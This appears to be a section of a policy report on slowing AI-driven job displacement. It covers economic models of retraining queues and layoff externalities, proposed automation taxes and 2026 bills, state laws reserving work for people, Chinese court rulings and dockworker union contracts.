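A firm that lays someone off at the peak also makes everybody else in the queue wait longer. Levy Yeyati estimates that each extra worker displaced at the peak costs society 2.51 years of average earnings. The worker loses 1.22 years of this, and the other 1.29 are an externality that falls on the rest of the queue.

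Five years after the peak, the cost to others is only 0.46 years of earnings, partly because the queue is shorter and partly because the model gives less weight to later losses. If capacity were twice as large, the cost at the peak would be 0.31 years. An experiment that Levy Yeyati cites offers some evidence that displaced workers can hurt each other's prospects. It found that helping some job seekers could make it harder for others to find work, but this was because they were competing for vacancies, not because training was scarce.

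The model implies that only some firms should wait. Average pay in the survey was about $74,000 a year. If a firm that pays none of these costs displaces a worker five years after the peak instead of at the peak, it reduces the total harm by about 1.29 years of pay. Spread over the five years and discounted at the model's 4% rate, that is about $28,000 a year. If the firm would save less than that by replacing the worker early, society would be better off if the firm waited. If the firm would save $60,000 a year by using AI, it should go ahead.

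Crowding among job seekers is therefore a good reason to postpone automation that barely saves money, which Daron Acemoglu calls "so-so" automation, but a weak reason to postpone automation that saves most of a worker's salary. If AI keeps getting cheaper, more automation will save that much.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Nobody has measured retraining capacity, as Levy Yeyati acknowledges. His model's reference capacity would be about 4.5 million people a year. The main federal programme trained 37,119 displaced workers in its 2024 programme year. Most people find new work without that programme, so the true capacity is far larger than 37,119, but it could easily be half or double what he assumes. At half the reference capacity, 24.4% of displaced workers in the model leave the labour force even in the slow transition, and 45.3% in the fast one.

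In this table, a higher break-even gain means a stronger case for the slow transition. As capacity shrinks, that case gets stronger at first and then weakens.

| Capacity (share of the workforce per year) | Break-even gain, welfare | Break-even gain, market output |
|---|---|---|
| 5.25% | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| 2.63% | 7.2% | 12.0% |
| 1.31% | 9.0% | 15.5% |
| 0.66% | 8.1% | 14.5% |
| 0.44% | 7.6% | 13.6% |

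At the lowest capacity, retraining everyone would take about 72 years, so a 14.6-year transition overwhelms the system almost as badly as a 4.4-year one. Many people give up either way, and slowing down helps less. A country with very little capacity would benefit more from a slowdown if it also expanded retraining. Once capacity is ample, expanding it further makes slowing down less necessary.

The amount of work that AI eventually automates matters about as much. Automating more work should also raise productivity more, so the last column below scales the OECD's upper estimate in proportion.

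| Share of work automated | Break-even gain, welfare | Break-even gain, market output | OECD upper estimate, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.8% | 4.8% | 6.7% |
| 35% | 7.2% | 12.0% | 9.4% |
| 45% | 9.9% | 17.4% | 12.0% |

The fast transition passes on welfare in every row, but on market output it passes only if AI automates a quarter of all work. The break-even gains rise faster than the amount of automation because the same capacity has to handle more displaced workers. The OECD's estimates date from 2024, and AI has improved a great deal since. Better AI could increase the gains per task, which would favour a faster transition, or the number of automated tasks, which would favour a slower one.

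The model counts every automated job as a displaced worker, even if the person who held it was about to retire, so it leaves out the advantage of slow job loss that Autor stresses most. If workers' ages were spread evenly over a 40-year career, more than a third of the people in the affected jobs would retire during a 14.6-year transition, compared with about a ninth during a 4.4-year one. Accounting for these retirements would probably make the slow transition look considerably better. So would counting the damage to health and towns, which the model omits, or giving extra weight to losses that fall on a minority.

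Other simplifications make fast job loss look more harmful than it is. The model assumes that someone who gives up after years in the queue loses as many years of future work as someone who gives up immediately, although the first person is closer to retirement. It also places no value on the free time people have while they wait.

An ageing workforce could also make fast job loss more harmful. In an earlier paper, *Too Old to Adjust* (2026), Levy Yeyati divides displaced workers by age. Older workers are less likely to complete retraining and more likely to give up, so displacement does more harm in an ageing country even if its capacity stays the same.

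### Borrowing and being stuck

Two other models give different reasons to slow automation. Neither has a queue, so a worker's chance of moving to a new job doesn't directly fall when many others are trying to move too.

| | Why speed does harm | How much to slow down |
|---|---|---|
| Levy Yeyati | Displaced workers share limited retraining capacity | Compares two speeds and doesn't look for the best one |
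| Beraja and Zorzi | Displaced workers can't borrow until their pay recovers | Reach the halfway point of automation in 22 years instead of 16 |
| Lehr and Restrepo | Workers stay in declining jobs for decades | Enough to match a temporary tax of about 10% |

*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) models a displaced worker whose income falls at first and partly recovers once she finds a new occupation. Her productivity falls permanently by 18% when she moves, because some of her skills don't transfer. She wants to borrow against her later pay to get through the early years but can't, so a dollar of wages is worth more to her now than it will be later. Firms ignore this when they decide how quickly to automate, so they automate too fast. Slowing automation lets her keep more of her income in the years when she needs it most.

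Beraja and Zorzi fitted their model to American routine work since 1980. At the best speed of automation in the model, workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%. The overall gain is small, at 0.20%. The 2022 working paper put it at 4%, so its exact size should be treated with caution. They also found that the gain is larger when pay in automated jobs falls behind faster than it did after 1980, which could well happen with AI.

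The government could instead compensate displaced workers directly. To help them as much as the slowdown does, it would have to pay each one about $19,000 on average, or roughly $1.1 trillion in total. Delay looks cheap by comparison, mainly because other people bear its costs through lower incomes, which don't appear in the government's budget.

Lehr and Restrepo start from evidence that people hardly ever leave a declining line of work. Their model matches the pay losses in routine jobs when only 2.7% of affected workers move to other work each year, and those from the China shock when 1.8% do. At those rates, half of the workers would have left after about 26 years in the first case and 38 in the second. That is close to the pace of retirement, and it fits Autor's view that occupations change between generations.

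Lehr and Restrepo estimate that automation cost workers in the affected routine jobs the equivalent of 6% to 8% of their consumption. An optimal tax on automation, gradually phased out, would have reduced that loss to less than 2%, while costing other workers 1 to 2 percentage points. If workers can save, the best policy in their model blocks the automation completely for about six years. This has the same effect as announcing a technology six years before anyone may use it, which gives people time to save.

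They reach a similar conclusion about Colombia, which cut its tariffs drastically over the two years from 1990. They calculate that a quarter of the original tariffs should still have been in place ten years later. The rapid cut would have made sense if workers had been able to leave the affected industries at about 20% a year, but the real rate was nearer 3%.

In Lehr and Restrepo's model, making automation technology improve 50% more slowly, with no tax, reduced overall welfare by 0.2%. Affected workers gained from the delay, but the country had worse technology in the meantime. A modest tax protects the same workers with less harm to overall welfare, because firms give up only the automation that was barely profitable, and the government collects revenue that it can share out. Once the best tax is in place, faster technological progress always makes the country better off in their model.

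## Taxes and subsidies that would slow or redirect automation

Lehr and Restrepo's modest tax stops only the automation that saves employers little money. Suppose the government charges an employer $15,000 for each job it automates with AI. A firm that would save $10,000 keeps the worker, while a firm that would save $35,000 goes ahead. AI companies can keep improving their models, and employers can still use them where they save the most.

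The effect of a tax depends on what is taxed. A tax on the computing power that trains models would slow AI development. A tax on AI use would mainly slow adoption, although it would also leave AI companies with less to invest. A charge for replacing workers comes closest to slowing only displacement, but it is not the usual proposal. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a survey for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, lists only four automation taxes on employers.

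### The AI Layoff Trap

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue for a tax on automation because workers are also customers. When a firm lays people off, it keeps all the savings on wages, but other firms bear most of the resulting drop in spending.

This example applies the paper's illustrative values to a wage of $50,000. Seven competing firms each have 100 workers. AI can do a worker's job for $15,000, which saves $35,000. Laid-off workers recover 30% of their lost pay through new jobs or benefits, so each has $35,000 less to spend. They would have spent half of that at the seven firms. Each layoff therefore reduces the firms' combined sales by $17,500, but the firm that made the layoff loses only $2,500 of that.

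Some jobs are harder to automate than others, so the cost of installing AI rises by $500 with each additional job, from $250 for the first to $49,750 for the hundredth. A firm keeps replacing workers until the next installation would cost more than the firm would gain from it.

```
jobs each firm replaces       =  (35,000 -  2,500) / 500  =  65
jobs that would suit all seven  =  (35,000 - 17,500) / 500  =  35
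```

Every firm would earn more if they all stopped at 35, but none has a reason to stop alone. This table shows the change in one firm's profit compared with a market where no firm automates.

| | The other six replace 35 workers each | The other six replace 65 workers each |
|---|---|---|
| This firm replaces 35 | +$306,000 | −$144,000 |
| This firm replaces 65 | +$531,000 | +$81,000 |

Whatever its rivals do, the firm earns more by replacing 65 workers. All seven firms do so, and each gains $81,000 instead of $306,000. More competition makes the problem worse, because each firm bears a smaller share of the lost sales. A monopolist would replace 35 of every 100 workers, while firms with very many competitors would replace 70.

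### Why only a tax works in this model

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas tested six policies. Applied to the same example, their formulas give these results.

| Policy | Jobs each firm replaces | Jobs that would suit all seven |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 35 |
| A tax on profits | 65 | 35 |
| A universal basic income | 65 | 35 |
| Retraining, so that laid-off workers recover 60% of their pay | 67 | 50 |
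| Giving workers all the profits | 61 | 35 |
| An agreement among four of the seven firms | 50 at those four, 65 at the rest | 35 |
| A tax of $15,000 per automated job | 35 | 35 |

A profits tax takes the same percentage whatever the firm decides, so it doesn't change which choice is most profitable. A basic income goes to people with and without jobs, so a layoff still reduces spending by the same amount. Retraining narrows the gap because it lets laid-off workers spend more. An agreement to hold back would work if all seven firms kept to it, but each could earn more by breaking it. The $15,000 tax equals the sales that the six rivals lose from a layoff, so each firm takes the whole loss into account.

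The six policies did not include a legal limit on how many jobs a firm may automate. In this example, a limit of 35 jobs would have the same effect as the tax. Unlike a limit, a tax would raise money that the government could spend on retraining. If retraining worked, laid-off workers would recover more of their pay and the tax could fall.

### How much the result depends on lost spending

If laid-off workers moved to better-paid jobs, firms in the same model would automate too little, and the right policy would be to subsidize automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider such moves unlikely because laid-off workers in the past usually lost pay for a long time.

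How the firms' owners spend their profits also matters, though less. The basic model assumes they spend none in this market. If they spent half there, each of the seven firms in the example would still replace 61 workers, even though all seven would be better off if each replaced 35. The model also assumes that the fees firms pay for AI leave the market, although AI companies' staff and suppliers buy things too.

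Firms in the model always sell everything they make, so lost spending lowers prices. The calculation counts the lower prices as a loss to sellers but leaves out the gain to buyers. It also leaves out the central bank, which would normally respond to weak spending by cutting interest rates.

The clearest sign of the trap would be falling profits during mass layoffs, and the two economists accept that nothing on that scale has happened. Their argument is a good reason to prepare a tax, but the $15,000 figure should not be taken as an estimate of the right rate.

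### Payments between firms

In *The Reverse Big Push*, Banerjee and Wang (2026) start from the same link between wages and sales but propose a temporary remedy. They consider local service firms, such as law and architecture firms, that already use AI. Each firm can keep a full team to work with the AI or let the AI take over part of the team's work.

Suppose a firm's full team costs $1 million a year and AI fees take 10% of its sales. Halving the team saves $500,000 but raises AI fees to 40% of sales, because the AI does more of the work and clients pay less for the result. Each firm sells $1.8 million of services if every firm in town keeps its full team. If they all automate, local people have less to spend and each firm's sales fall to $1.6 million.

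| Annual profit | The others keep their teams | The others automate |
|---|---|---|
| This firm keeps its team | $620,000 | $440,000 |
| This firm automates | $580,000 | $460,000 |

Here each firm does best by doing what the other firms do, keeping its team if they keep theirs and automating if they automate. The town can get stuck with automation even though every firm would earn $160,000 more if they all kept their full teams. Expectations can also decide the outcome, because a firm that expects its neighbours to automate has a reason to cut staff before local sales fall.

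Banerjee and Wang propose making firms that automate pay firms that keep their teams. In the example, a difference of just over $20,000 a year would make it worth rebuilding a team, not counting the cost of hiring and training. The payments need no public money. They stop once firms have rebuilt their teams, because keeping the teams is then profitable without the payments. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, by contrast, firms would go back to replacing 65 workers as soon as the tax ended.

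Carmakers already make payments like these in California and China, where those that sell too few electric cars must buy credits from those that sell more. The credits speed up a technology instead of slowing it, but they show that governments can run such a system. However, human teams are much harder to count than electric cars.

The proposal also relies on teams doing better work than AI alone. If AI improves enough, automation becomes the only stable outcome, and temporary payments can't prevent it. Even before then, if too few teams are left, rebuilding them may cost more than it is worth. The model assumes that AI fees leave the region, which is more realistic for a town in Ohio or a country with no AI industry than for the United States as a whole.

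### A tax that ends, and a low rate

Earlier research on robots also supports a temporary tax. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles model a workforce in which older people can't change occupation but young people can choose one with robots in mind. According to Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's summary, the best tax falls to zero as the displaced generation retires. A tax that began in 2027 to protect people aged 45 and over would end by about 2049. A tax on AI might have to last longer, because students can't easily predict which occupations AI will affect within ten years.

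Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning estimated in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023) that the best tax on robots would be only 1% to 3.7% of their value. A robot tax can reduce inequality, but income tax already achieves much of that reduction, and a higher robot tax would lower output further. The estimate is for factory robots and doesn't count lost spending or the longer queue for retraining.

The temporary tax in Lehr and Restrepo's work is about 10%, while the $15,000 charge in the Layoff Trap example doubles the price of the AI. Economists who favour a tax therefore agree much more on its direction than on its size.

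### How the tax code treats people and machines

In the United States, the employer and the worker each pay 7.65% of an ordinary salary in payroll tax, and the worker also pays income tax. Neither tax applies to work done by a machine. The Tax Foundation, a research group that generally favours lower taxes, denies that the American tax code favours automation, because firms can deduct wages from their taxable profits but can't always deduct the full cost of equipment. That is fair if one looks only at the tax on company profits.

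When a firm can deduct the full cost of equipment immediately, even the profits tax may have no effect on the decision to buy it. Suppose a company pays 21% tax on profits and spends $100,000 on a machine that will bring in $110,000 a year later. The deduction saves it $21,000, so the machine costs $79,000 after tax. The company later pays $23,100 in tax on the $110,000 and keeps $86,900, a return of 10%. It would have earned the same return without the tax.

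In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the effective tax rate was 25.5% to 33.5% on labour and about 5% on equipment and software after the 2017 tax cuts.

An office that pays for AI by the token can deduct the fee as an ordinary expense, just as it deducts wages. Ending the immediate deduction for equipment would make data centres more expensive, but it would affect the office only if AI prices rose. For the office, most of the difference in tax between using AI and employing people comes from payroll and income taxes. The government could narrow that gap by cutting those taxes, but taxes on labour provide about three-quarters of federal revenue, according to Ramzanali. It could also tax AI or raise taxes on income from capital.

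South Korea has tried something close to the equipment reform. In 2017 it announced a cut of up to two percentage points in a tax break for companies that invest in automation. Newspapers called this the world's first robot tax, although it only reduced a subsidy.

**Pro-worker AI.** Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson have a broader plan that includes treating labour and capital more equally. According to Brookings, it would also use public investment and government purchasing to encourage AI that makes workers more valuable. The support assistant that suggested replies to agents is closer to this idea than a chatbot that answers customers on its own. But that assistant also let beginners match experienced colleagues, which could make experience less valuable, and a firm might later let the same software reply by itself. A tax credit for pro-worker AI would need a legal definition that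 covers such cases. Government purchasing is easier to start with, because a public hospital can specify in a contract that it wants software to help its nurses.

### Proposals in late 2026

The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which Representative Greg Casar introduced in August, is the proposal that comes closest to a national tax on AI use. AI companies would pay the larger of two taxes, one on the value of the tokens they process and the other on their AI sales. The rates would start at 2% for tokens and 3% for sales and rise with unemployment, according to a summary by the policy-tracking service PRIA (*AI Tax and Work Protection Act*). The money would pay for public jobs in areas such as childcare and housing.

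| Proposal | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Casar's bill | Tax AI use and pay for public jobs | Sent to two House committees in August |
| Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund | Tax AI and digital advertising at the largest technology companies to fund worker programmes and higher unemployment benefits | Introduced in September |
| Senator Mark Warner's bill | End immediate deductions for AI data centres | Introduced in July |
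| Senator Ron Wyden's plan | End several tax breaks for data centres and tax their receipts | Discussion paper published in August |
| Representative Andrea Salinas's bill | Charge data centres 1 cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity | Introduced in August |
| New York state bills | Tax companies that replace workers, or deny them subsidies | Introduced |

*Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly's Labor-Focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (Bramwell, 2026) is the source for the details of Kelly's bill, and *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* (Leddy) is the source for those of the data-centre proposals. The federal bills will lapse if this Congress doesn't pass them before it ends in early January. Senator Bernie Sanders has also called for taxes on automating technology, in a report rather than a bill.

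Only the New York bills directly target the replacement of workers. Most of the federal proposals would tax AI or data centres and spend the money on people who lose their jobs, so they would cushion job loss more than slow it.

*Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office, argues that his tax would also save jobs by helping to cancel the tax advantage of automation. The effect would be small at the starting rate. An employer that replaces a $50,000 worker with a $40,000 AI system saves about $3,800 in payroll tax and would pay at most $1,200 more for the AI. A 10% tax would add $4,000, roughly enough to cancel the advantage. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, has said his company would be willing to pay that much, according to Fortune (2026).

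A percentage tax also shrinks as AI gets cheaper. A fixed charge for each job AI replaces avoids this, but it requires the government to know which jobs those are.

### Defining automation

An insurer may cut 30 claims handlers because it is using AI, losing customers or sending the work abroad. If companies had to pay $15,000 for each job lost to AI, those that now exaggerate AI's role in layoffs would probably start to deny that it played a role.

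A government can avoid having to determine why workers were laid off by taxing all layoffs. American states already do this in a mild form, because employers whose former staff claim more unemployment benefit generally pay a higher rate of unemployment tax. But John Cochrane warns that any limit on dismissals makes firms more cautious about hiring, and a large layoff tax would have this effect.

Tokens are easier to measure, since AI companies count them to bill their customers. But a firm can run an open-weight model, which anyone may download, on its own computers, where no AI company counts the tokens. Casar's bill would tax the firm if it used the model to reduce workforce costs, so the government would again have to determine whether it had done so.

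Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that tax authorities can demand payroll and purchasing records, and that even a rough tax would help. In the example, half the ideal tax, or $7,500 a job, would recover three-quarters of the profit that firms lose by automating too much. But a tax of $30,000, twice the ideal, would do as much harm as no tax.

### Firms that never hired

A tax on layoffs, like a limit on them, would not affect a new company that starts with AI, because it has nobody to dismiss. The tax would also miss most of the displacement so far, which has come from firms hiring fewer young people.

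A tax on AI use would reach new companies too. The government could return the money to employers as a credit for each employee, which would reward both hiring and keeping staff. This would be expensive because most of the credit would go to jobs that AI doesn't threaten. A $1,000 credit for each of about 160 million American employees would cost $160 billion a year, and a 3% tax would raise that much only if annual AI sales were more than $5 trillion. A credit for young workers in exposed occupations would be much cheaper, though firms might relabel jobs to qualify.

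### Work that moves abroad

Opponents of a tax on computing power warn that it would push investment to other countries (for example, Ostertag, 2026, *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*). Leddy reports that the Tax Foundation makes a similar objection to the Wyden and Warner proposals. This is a serious problem for a tax on data centres, because an American firm can use a model that runs abroad.

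A sales tax can apply to any customer in the United States, wherever the model runs. Many countries already charge value-added tax on foreign digital services this way. The tax still wouldn't reach an American bank that cancels its own AI contract and hires a call centre in Manila that uses AI. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest a charge at the border, like those on goods from countries with weak carbon rules. But the share of a phone service that AI provides is harder to estimate than the emissions from a tonne of steel.

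### Taxing useful software

A token tax falls on all AI users, including those who displace no workers. It would raise the price of both the assistant that helped customer support agents solve more problems and a chatbot that replaced them. Economist Brian Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, compares a tax on computing power to "taxing ladders to protect the people climbing trees with their bare hands".

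In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) propose distinguishing between AI services that people consume and AI that firms use as productive capital. The distinction makes sense for their purpose, which is to find revenue to replace taxes on wages. But a tax that exempted productive capital would also exempt an insurer's claims software, so it would do little to slow the replacement of claims handlers.

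Gordon and Patel argue in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* that a tax that sharply reduces AI use raises little money, while one that raises a lot probably does little to slow AI. They would rather tax income from capital more effectively. That could help pay for support, but by the reasoning in the Layoff Trap, a general tax on profits would not change how many workers a firm replaces.

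Jonathan Choi and Paul Connell propose taxing AI use when real wages fall and subsidising it when they rise, with an independent body setting the rate. The government would first remove the existing difference between taxes on labour and capital. In the abstract in TaxProf Blog's *Choi & Connell* (2026), they argue that any fixed policy does serious harm if it rests on the wrong guess about whether AI replaces workers or makes them more valuable. An alternative version would tie the rate to unemployment caused by AI, which economists can't yet measure reliably. Wages are easier to measure, but they can also fall because of a recession or an oil shock, and the tax would then make AI more expensive even though AI hadn't caused the fall.

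## Rules and agreements that keep people in the work

An employer can pay a tax on automation and automate anyway. Laws and union contracts can also slow the replacement of workers. Some laws reserve certain jobs for people, and some union contracts set the terms on which an employer may bring in new machines.

| How the brake works | Example | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reserves a role for people | Illinois laws on therapists and community college teachers | Passed in 2025 |
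| Requires a person to make a decision | California's law on health insurance decisions | In force since January 2025 |
| Makes employers report job losses due to AI | The federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Introduced but not passed |
| Makes dismissal harder or more expensive | Chinese rulings on workers replaced by AI | Published since December 2025 |
| Settles the terms of automation in a union contract | East and Gulf Coast dockworkers' contract | Runs until 2030 |
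| Lets AI into the work in stages | Utah's pilot for acne prescriptions | Began in October 2026 |

Nobody has measured whether these six examples slowed job loss. Most are less than two years old, and several had other aims, such as protecting patients.

### Jobs that only a person may do

Therapists in Illinois have had legal protection from AI since August 2025, when the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* took effect. AI may not talk to clients as a therapist would, judge their emotions or make treatment decisions, and a licensed professional has to approve any treatment plan it drafts. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. The Act's stated purpose is consumer protection, but Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025) quotes a statement that the law is also meant to protect the jobs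 of the state's thousands of behavioural health providers.

The law lets AI schedule appointments, process bills and keep client records. A clinic has to keep its therapists, but it can replace its receptionist and billing clerk with AI.

If AI therapy works, the Illinois law may hurt patients who can't find or afford a therapist. The law exempts self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy, so people in the state can probably still discuss their depression with a general chatbot. But they can't legally buy therapy from a chatbot built and tested for that purpose, which might be safer than a general one.

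Illinois's community college law, *Public Act 104-0201*, bars courses from using AI as the "sole source of instruction" in place of a qualified teacher, though teachers may still use AI. Mike Porfirio, who sponsored the law in the state senate, said it would "protect the jobs of our teachers", according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Porfirio works to shield students, teachers from artificial intelligence instructors*.

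The word "sole" would still let colleges cut many teaching jobs. Suppose ten lecturers teach two statistics classes each. If AI explains the material and marks the homework, two lecturers could take ten classes each. All 20 classes would still have a human teacher, but eight lecturers would lose their jobs.

An analysis by the California State Assembly describes similar laws that the state passed for its community colleges in 2024 and 2025. In 2026 California extended the protection to faculty at California State University (Office of Senator Sabrina Cervantes, *Cervantes’ Bill to Prevent California State University Faculty from Being Replaced*) and to employees of public schools. Brookings lists pending bills in other states that would cover media workers and truck drivers. It isn't clear that any college was about to teach courses with AI alone, so the college laws may not have saved any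 jobs yet.

### Decisions that need a person

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act of 2024 lets health insurers use AI to sort and assess requests for treatment, but only a doctor or another qualified professional may deny, delay or reduce treatment on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary. According to Brookings, politically diverse states have since enacted some form of this rule.

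The California law seems to let insurers automate approvals, so the number of jobs it protects depends on how many requests insurers want to refuse and how long a person spends on each one.

Human review can take very little time. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months after software flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. At that speed, one doctor could refuse 300,000 claims in 100 hours, or two and a half weeks of work. A daily limit on how many cases one person may decide would protect more jobs and probably more patients, but it would also raise premiums or make patients wait longer.

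California has also tried to keep people in customer service. From January 2027, companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must make a good-faith effort to connect customers to a person within 15 minutes when they ask for one, or offer an appointment within one business day (GovBuddy, *AB 1609*, 2026). The first violation can cost a company up to $5,000 and each later one up to $10,000. The Communications Workers of America sponsored the law, according to the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026).

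Under this law, the number of jobs depends on how many customers ask for a person. Suppose a company gets 10,000 enquiries a day from Californians, and each takes a human agent ten minutes. If 40% of customers ask for a person, the company needs about 83 agents working eight hours each without a pause. If a better chatbot cuts that share to 10%, it needs about 21. This is sensible, because the company can employ fewer agents as AI gets better at helping people, but the law won't save many jobs if customers come to prefer the chatbot.

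An earlier draft would have given companies five minutes to connect a customer to a person. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called the time limits too rigid. In CalChamber's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), business groups warned that the bill would impose "massive costs" that would affect the price and quality of service. The final version is easier to comply with, but also easier to get around. The human agent may work for a contractor, and the law doesn't restrict where the agent works, so a call from California may be answered in Manila. A company that has closed its phone line by 1 January 2027 doesn't have to reopen it if customers can promptly reach a person another way.

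Another California law signed in September, SB 947, bans employers from using AI to discipline or fire workers without human oversight. Employers can still decide to replace workers with software.

### Notice of AI layoffs

Laws that require notice of layoffs give workers time to look for another job, but they don't stop an employer from replacing anyone. Governments could also use the notices to judge when they need stronger measures to slow job loss.

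California already requires employers with at least 75 workers to give 60 days' notice before they lay off 50 or more. The first version of a 2026 bill, SB 951, would have required 90 days' notice whenever AI or other automation eliminated the jobs of 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was less, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a weaker version on 30 September. Employers will have to disclose AI's role in layoffs, but the existing thresholds, notice period and penalties stay the same, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*.

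The law takes effect in July 2027 (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). The state will then publish a summary of AI-related job losses every quarter. Connecticut introduced its own disclosure rule in October 2026.

New York's experience suggests that such figures may be nearly useless. In 2025 the state began asking employers to say on layoff notices whether AI was a cause. Giella reports that no employer named AI in the following year. Yet employers across the country publicly blamed AI for many of the job cuts they announced in 2026. AI may have caused few of the New York layoffs large enough to need a notice, or companies may boast about AI to investors but leave it out when they write to the state. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that a checkbox on the notice would achieve little without clear guidance.

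Under the U.S. Senate's proposed *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), companies would report every three months how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI. They would also report vacancies left open because of AI, according to Foley & Lardner's *Navigating Workplace AI When Federal, State Policies Clash* (2026). A Republican and a Democrat introduced the bill, which went to a committee in November 2025, and a House version followed in June 2026.

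The vacancy count is the most useful part, because it would show jobs lost through attrition, which layoff notices don't cover. An employer could hide these losses by deleting the positions from its plans before they counted as vacancies.

New York could get similar figures without Congress. In June its legislature passed a bill that would make businesses with more than 50 employees report every year on how AI affects their hiring, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). The bill's sponsors were still asking Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it in late August, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

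### What Chinese courts have ruled

Chinese courts have rejected one legal justification for layoffs due to AI. China's Labour Contract Law lets an employer end a contract if a major change in "objective circumstances" makes the contract impossible to carry out. Several employers argued that AI was such a change, and lost. The courts have not banned layoffs due to AI, despite headlines such as Swezey's *Chinese court rules firms can’t lay off workers on AI grounds* (2026).

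| Worker | What the employer did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Map data collector in Beijing, employed since 2009 | Switched to automated collection in 2024 and dismissed him | Arbitrators and two courts ruled against the employer |
| Quality supervisor in Hangzhou, employed since 2022 | Offered him a lower post with a 40% pay cut and dismissed him when he refused | Arbitrators and two courts ruled against the employer |
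| Graphic designer in Guangzhou, employed for over three years | Dismissed him with 41,000 yuan ($6,000) in severance | Two courts ruled against the employer, which had to pay 35,000 yuan more |

In the Beijing case, the arbitrators and judges reasoned that a company chooses to adopt AI and can foresee the consequences, so it can't pass the risk on to its employees. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) contrasts this with the unforeseeable events beyond a company's control that the law is meant to cover. The Hangzhou court gave relocation and mergers as typical examples of a major change, according to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026). The court also ruled that the lower-paid post was not a reasonable alternative.

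The usual remedy for an unlawful dismissal is double severance. Ordinary severance is roughly one month's pay for each year of service, so the map collector would get about 15 months' pay, or 30 when doubled. If AI saves his employer his whole salary, the company recovers the extra severance in about 15 months. For an employee with three years of service, it would do so in about three months. The rulings work much like a layoff tax that gives long-serving employees the most protection.

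These rules don't help people looking for a first job, and by making dismissals expensive they may make employers more reluctant to hire them. Nearly one in six Chinese people aged 16 to 24 couldn't find work in June, according to Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026).

Employers also have legal ways around the rulings, such as negotiating a departure with the worker. Taylor Wessing points out that the law permits collective redundancies after "major technological innovation", under a different article that applies to cuts of at least 20 people or a tenth of the staff. A company may therefore find it easier to justify replacing a whole department than one designer, though it has to follow a stricter procedure.

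Eli Friedman, who studies Chinese labour at Cornell University, told Michigan Public that the state lacks the capacity and the interest to enforce its labour laws rigorously. Workers usually have to bring their own cases. The Hangzhou supervisor had to win in arbitration and then twice in court (Pak, 2026, *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI*). The published cases don't show how many employers kept someone on because of the rulings, or how many dismissed workers never complained.

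The Chinese government still promotes AI despite the rulings. It expects more than 90% of the country to use AI agents and similar tools by 2030. A country can evidently push companies to adopt AI quickly while making them pay more to dismiss the people AI replaces.

### Union contracts

The 2023 Hollywood writers' contract, reached after a strike of nearly five months, bars studios from treating AI as a writer, giving it a writing credit or forcing writers to use it. Studios must also disclose when material they give writers came from AI. The contract also sets a minimum number of writers for many television series, which probably protects jobs more directly than the AI clauses do.

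The writers' union contract couldn't make studios produce more television. The union counted 42% fewer television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season than in the season before. The strike explains some of that drop, and studios were also ordering fewer series, so any effect of the AI clauses would be hard to find in these figures. The clauses also don't cover advertising copywriters or translators, who do similar work outside the union.

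The best precedent for slowing displacement without limiting adoption is a 1960 agreement between the West Coast dockworkers' union and employers. The union agreed to let employers bring in machines and end rules that made them hire more men than a job needed. In return, the employers paid about $29 million over five and a half years to fund early retirement and guarantee the regular workers' income if machines left them with too little work.

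Employers got more cargo moved per hour, and the regular dockworkers kept their jobs. Trade was growing quickly, so employers hardly had to use the income guarantee. That makes it hard to know how well the agreement would have worked in a shrinking industry. The guarantee also left out junior "class B" workers and casual labourers, who were the first to lose work when it was scarce. Young people who might have become dockworkers had no say in the agreement.

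Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts closed their ports for three days in October 2024, and the contract they approved in February 2025 raises pay by about 62% over six years. It also bans fully automated equipment and allows partly automated cranes only on terms that protect jobs. Unlike the 1960 agreement, which bought workers' consent to new machines, this contract keeps some machines out, so it limits adoption as well as job loss.

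Nobody has yet worked out what the 2025 contract costs shippers and their customers. Employers may be able to avoid some of that cost by sending cargo through Canada or Mexico, but most goods bound for New York or Houston have few cheap alternatives.

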